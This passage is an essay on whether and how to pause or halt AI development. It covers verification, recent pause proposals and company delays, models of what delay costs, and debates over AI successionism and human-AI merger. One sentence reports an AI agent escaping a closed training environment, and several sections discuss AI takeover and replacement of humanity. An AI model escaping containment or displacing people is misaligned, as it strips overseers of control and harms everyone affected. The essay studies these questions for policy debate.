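To hold it still for decades, governments would have to restrict research as well. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some such restrictions. Regular interviews with the fairly small number of top researchers might work while people do the research, but interviews would do little to stop an AI from making the discoveries itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that companies may automate this kind of work relatively early.

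### What people have tried since 2023

The open letter that Elon Musk signed in March 2023 called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, to be imposed by governments if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, no government intervened, and within four months Musk had announced xAI. The letter's failure is good evidence that companies will not stop together just because someone asks. It is little guide to whether an enforced agreement would work, because nobody offered the companies any assurance that their rivals would stop too.

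The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a legal ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Because the statement names conditions for lifting the ban, it proposes a pause rather than a halt. But those conditions might never be met, and Hanson would presumably see little difference.

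Companies have begun to delay their own work. Constantin reports that OpenAI has disclosed pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Anthropic wants time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that this wait could get longer.

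*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". It is tiny by the standard of the nuclear treaties. But the two delays show that a leading company can hold back for a while without waiting for everyone else. Under the simplest version of the race argument, no leading company should ever do this. Both companies want rules that bind their competitors before they go much further, and Amodei has asked Congress for them.

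Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal, published the same day, would limit what AI can do rather than how much computing goes into it. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Constantin points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for violations.

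A limit on ability has the advantage that cheaper training does not weaken it. But perplexity may be a poor measure of ability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A company could then keep its model's text prediction within the limit while training it to carry out longer and more dangerous tasks. If a company can measure an ability only after training, the model already exists by then and someone can copy it.

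Others are trying courts and diplomacy. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of their most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings. A win might stop several of the world's leading developers, but a Californian court cannot order a Chinese company to stop work in China. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Governments could sign such a compact without slowing AI development, though a slowdown would need independent checks first.

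*Plan A* is the most detailed of the recent proposals. Under it, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and gradually raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development for about ten years, once AI roughly matched the smartest people, and use those AIs to work out how to make more capable ones safe. Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

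Plan A presents its deal as unlikely to last more than a few decades. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, that hidden chips would slowly become more dangerous, and that cheaper computing would eventually make inspection hopeless. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that during a long pause, countries would accumulate chips and learn of methods that the deal forbids them to use. A country that broke the deal could use all of them at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Each year, countries would therefore be more tempted to cheat and more afraid that others would. Limiting chip production and research would reduce this buildup, but it would also make the deal costlier and more intrusive.

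The plan also has to be fair enough for both sides to sign. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays the lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Alexander thinks China might accept *Plan A* because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Persuading the Americans may be harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with similar inspections, acknowledges the loss of the American lead as one of its drawbacks.

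### Does belief in inevitability make itself true?

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay for *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence help bring it about by attracting money and talent and making other uses of those resources look unrealistic. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who made the general point that powerful people's faith in technology as the driving force of history "has real consequences", even if history has other causes.

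Maas's collection includes an example of such a belief working in the opposite direction. Mechanised sawmills were profitable and needed no new discovery, yet for centuries hardly anyone in England invested in them because people wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

Belief can decide the outcome of the race between two powers only if each side would stop once it trusted the other to stop too.

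Peter Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the ban harder to enforce. He therefore wants governments to start recording where chips are, keep chip-making concentrated and develop reliable monitoring now, before anyone has decided on a halt. These steps are fairly cheap, and a government could take them even if it doubts that a halt is necessary or possible.

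## What delay would cost, and whose losses count

Recording where AI chips are would do little harm, but halting AI development might do a great deal, because people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence could perhaps have cured. Whether a delay would still be worthwhile depends on whose losses we count. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that people could use a ten-year delay to make it safer. How far would the risk have to fall to justify the wait?

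### People who are alive now

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so a ten-year delay would lose about 7% of those now alive before any benefit arrived. A person picked at random has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today. If everyone waits, that person has a 93% chance of living to see the launch, and then has to survive it too. Waiting improves the odds only if

0.93 × (1 − later risk) > 0.80

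so the risk has to fall below about 14%. A two-year wait would lose only 1.5% of people, so it would pay if it brought the risk below about 19%. But if today's risk were 5%, no ten-year delay could pay, because more people would die waiting than a perfectly safe launch could save.

This calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would end nearly all death as soon as it arrived, and that medicine would make no major progress without it. Both assumptions favour an early launch.

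Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the same trade-off in much more detail. He objects to comparing the launch to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but will certainly die without treatment.

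His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true at any risk below 97%. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

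Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if this is negative. In words, people should keep waiting as long as another year makes the launch safer by more than it costs in ordinary deaths. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% before the launch and 0.07% after it, the formula gives these delays:

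| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish that work. If there is hardly any progress, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

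These results depend heavily on a death rate that is too high for the near future. A constant 2.5% yearly risk of dying gives people 40 more years on average, but real people's risk rises with age, so most of the deaths come later. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom himself cites amount to about 0.75% a year. At his 2.5% rate, 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, and in our example the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best delay, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people waiting would also be ageing, but it shows that the case for hurrying is weaker than his tables suggest.

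Bostrom also allows for the possibility that a person's thousandth year matters less to them than their fortieth. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. To represent this, he uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes the value of a life grow with its length to the power of 0.74. Applied directly to years of life, this figure implies that people would accept a 40% risk of immediate death for the chance to double their remaining years (0.6 × 2^0.74 ≈ 1). Most people are surely more cautious than that, and assuming more caution would make the optimal delay in the model longer.

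In his more realistic models, the best time to pause is near the end, once a superintelligence exists. Until then, safety researchers can only work on weaker systems. He expects a burst of progress once they can test the real one directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore often recommends pausing for months or a few years at that point, and sometimes recommends hurrying to reach it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That burst is plausible but not established. A pause at that stage would also begin when a dangerous model already exists, which is when MIRI's Peter Barnett thinks a halt becomes hardest to enforce.

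Better medicine could affect the losses from delay more than any of the factors above. Bostrom calculates that if treatments were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would cause smaller losses than waiting 10 years would without them. He thinks AI well short of superintelligence might produce such treatments, but he does not estimate how likely this is.

The young and the old also have conflicting interests, which averages hide. In our example, someone with a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years gains from waiting if that lowers the risk below about 19%. Someone with a 50% chance of dying should want to launch immediately, even if waiting would remove the risk. Bostrom argues that people who want policy to give extra weight to the worst off should favour a shorter delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

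One could answer that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, and that the young deserve the same chance. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Who agreed to the operation?

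In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish statistician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He complains that Bostrom considers only the people alive today, and almost nothing about them except how long and how well they live. Most people also care what happens after they die. Häggström doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

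Bostrom concedes part of this. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the choice for all future people as well, but left that out because the text was getting too long. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that its moral stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. Häggström anticipated this defence and was not satisfied by it, because he thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first.

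Häggström's better objection is about consent, which Bostrom does not discuss. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, since a single refusal would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

A supporter of an early launch could reply that a halt also needs consent, because it takes away the last hope of dying people who would rather take the risk. That is a fair point, and a reason to ask people about both launching and halting. The answers might not favor speed, since Williams notes that handing control to AI, one possible result of a launch, is extremely unpopular with the general public.

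### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument for haste. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of happy people, so each year we delay settling the accessible universe means fewer such lives.

But he concludes that people who want to maximise happiness should put safety ahead of speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years.

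On these assumptions, ten years are one hundred-millionth of the future. In our example, a person who counts the whole future would find waiting worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 20% by even a millionth of a percentage point. For a person who counts only those now alive, the risk would have to fall by six percentage points. The two can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to wait.

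Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many people now use it to mean the loss from extinction. *Astronomical waste*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points this out. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and Bostrom's argument is one reason many of them put so much weight on preventing extinction.

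The argument supports a very long delay only if waiting is safe. A civilisation that holds back might be destroyed by a nuclear war or an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have prevented. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk of launching. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting lose 1% of the expected future, and in our example the launch risk has to fall below about 19.2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that selfish leaders would accept even higher risks, since they care about their own survival and have less time.

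Some philosophers reject the premise that merely possible people count. They agree that burying nuclear waste carelessly can wrong people who will be born in 200 years, but deny that we wrong anyone by not creating them. On their view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills and the projects it cuts short, but leaving galaxies empty is not a further tragedy. I suspect most people's views fall in between, which would justify more caution than Bostrom's 2026 models support and less than his 2003 argument does.

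### All minds, including AI successors

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks that many supporters of delay misapply the argument about future people. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed or displaced us might build one that filled the galaxy. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, whatever their species, so they cannot treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future unless the AIs' lives would be worth less than human ones. Barnett suspects that many supporters really favour delay because they are attached to the human species as a category, which is not a utilitarian reason.

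He thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but he says that their interests often favour speed. If the risk from AI were 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would spare 1% of people from that danger, while about 8% would die of other causes in the meantime.

Some of his critics reply that they judge the future by their own values because they have no others to use. Our grandchildren will probably care about many of the same things we do, since they will share our genes and much of our culture, but AIs may not. Barnett answers that the AIs people actually build will have learned from human writing, and that the argument sounds parochial if we replace "human values" with "North American values". That comparison is a little unfair, because North Americans have far more in common with everyone else than humans might have with an unknown machine.

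Another reply is that AIs may not be conscious. Their civilisation, like that of Bostrom's outsourcers, would then contain no well-being to count. Barnett accepts that this would be a sound utilitarian argument for delay, but says that few people have worked it out in detail and that many effective altruists expect AIs to be conscious.

He concludes that since we know so little about what an AI civilisation would be like, we should suspend judgement about whether it would be worse than ours. But suspending judgement doesn't favour going ahead. Suppose our best guess is that an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one. A takeover would then waste a tenth of the future, which is still vastly more than a ten-year delay would waste. The case for delay disappears only if our best guess is almost exactly 100%, or higher, and ignorance gives us no reason to choose such a number.

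Waiting also keeps more options open. If people later learn that AIs can have rich and happy lives, they can still create such AIs, but they cannot reverse a launch that kills everyone. So although Barnett is right that the size of the future is not enough to show that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe, uncertainty about AI minds is a reason for a utilitarian to wait.

The table shows what each of these views implies about the original choice. It assumes a future of a billion years and, except in the third row, no other danger of extinction during the wait.

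| Who counts | What ten years of waiting would lose | How far the 20% risk must fall |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7% of them | Below 14% |
| All future people | A hundred-millionth of the future | By a millionth of a percentage point |
| All future people, with another danger of 0.1% a year | 1% of the future | Below about 19.2% |
| All minds, if AI successors are worth 90% as much | A hundred-millionth of the future | By a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point |
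| All minds, if AI successors are worth just as much | A hundred-millionth of the future | No fall is enough |

### Do cleverer minds have better values?

Successionists welcome replacement, at least if the successor is good enough, rather than only weighing it against other losses. Their case therefore depends on what makes a successor good, and some of them hope that greater intelligence will be enough to make it good.

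The usual objection is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but does not determine what it wants. For example, people who use contraception can understand that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires led to children, without feeling obliged to have more children. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers hoped for and want something else.

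A defender can say that some things really are good, and that a superintelligence would discover this as it would discover a theorem. It might, but it would still have to care about doing what is good. A successful con artist may know well that fraud is wrong, and his understanding of other people makes him good at it.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. It implies that intelligence does not guarantee good values, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones. AIs that learn from human writing may well absorb some human decency.

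The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) has a more careful version of the hope. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only to those that developers have already aligned and tested well. The AIs' values should then change as they reflect on philosophy. This is appealing because people who reflected on slavery eventually came to oppose it, and we presumably have moral blind spots of our own. But if an AI reflects for a year and then endorses something that horrifies us, we might be unable to tell whether it has reached a moral insight we lack or gone wrong.

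The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for another answer in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024. He agrees that we cannot count on other minds to be kind. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and lived among them until one killed him. But Carlsmith is uneasy about where this distrust leads. If slightly different values would ruin the future, then other people's values are a threat too, and each of us has a reason to seize control first.

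Carlsmith would rather build on the ways people have learned to live with others who want different things, such as tolerance, compromise and respect for boundaries. He would extend some of this to AIs, which may have interests of their own. By this standard, a good successor would not need to share our taste in music or sense of humour, as long as it left room for those who do. An AI that killed people for their resources would fail the standard, even if it had a rich inner life.

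This seems to me the best answer to whether our successors must share our values, but it has a weakness. People usually respect one another's boundaries partly because neighbours, police and armies can make them. Nobody could force a superintelligence to respect ours, so its makers would still have to get that part of its values right.

### The critics of 2026

In September 2025 Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York about his idea of a worthy successor, with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Over drinks, a researcher from a large AI company told her he would be content if humans did not survive, because AIs trained on our writing would carry on the human spirit.

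Samuel replies that value is always value *to* someone, that "we're valuable to us", and that nobody can rank species from outside the universe. A successionist can answer that if AIs become conscious, their lives will be valuable to them too. That is a reason to treat such AIs well once they exist, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to create them, let alone to get rid of people first.

Samuel also criticizes humanists who want people to stay exactly as they are. She points out that farming changed the shape of our jaws and that algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. She wants a humanism with a way to judge which changes to welcome, and thinks successionists are gaining ground partly because they offer a vision of the future while their opponents mostly just object.

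*The Memetics of AI Successionism* has a less flattering account of why the idea spreads. It suggests that people who work on AI while fearing its dangers feel a painful tension, and that a story in which replacement is good relieves it. That may explain why some people believe the idea, but people can accept a true idea for comfort as easily as a false one.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession* offers a more attractive version of successionism that does not try to maximise any single quantity. The commenter would be delighted to see a forest somewhere that was better than any that now exists, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. This is persuasive, though it mostly supports adding new kinds of minds while keeping the old ones. Häggström's point about consent also applies here. Adding minds might need only a majority's agreement, but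 it is hard to see how even a large majority could consent to extinction on behalf of everyone else.

### Is merger another form of replacement?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that critics of successionism have overlooked a larger problem. Many people in Silicon Valley, Torres says, reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans", radically altered versions of themselves, to take over from our species. Torres counts Sam Altman's hope of merging as an example. Ordinary humans would not inherit the world under either view.

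Some who want to become posthuman say everyone else could carry on as before. Torres finds this implausible. Ordinary humans would contribute nothing posthumans needed, while using land and energy that posthumans could put to other purposes. So merging would lead to extinction even if nobody intended it.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) also compares this ambition with twentieth-century eugenics. The essay opens with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. He then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

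The comparison with eugenics overlooks that eugenicists sterilised people by force, whereas most advocates of merging want adults to be free to alter themselves. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such movements, Ćirković (2026) calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Wanting to live longer and think faster is different from wanting humanity gone. If everyone freely chose to change over many generations, our species might disappear without anyone being killed, much as earlier human ancestors gradually became us. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much of what we care about survived.

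Merged people may not end up in charge. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander recalls that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone. Now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people can merge with AI, any similar period of human usefulness will have ended, and merged people will be only slightly less far behind AI than everyone else. If he is right, Torres is wrong about who would push ordinary humans aside, but both merged and unmerged people would be at the mercy of the AIs.

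Torres's prediction about coexistence is harder to dismiss. Rich societies support people who produce nothing and set aside land for animals, so people and animals can sometimes survive without being useful. But pensioners can vote, and wild animals, which can't, have lost most of their land. Advocates of merging who want ordinary humans to flourish alongside them would need to give those humans secure rights to land, energy and a say in the law, and explain who would enforce those rights against far more powerful beings.
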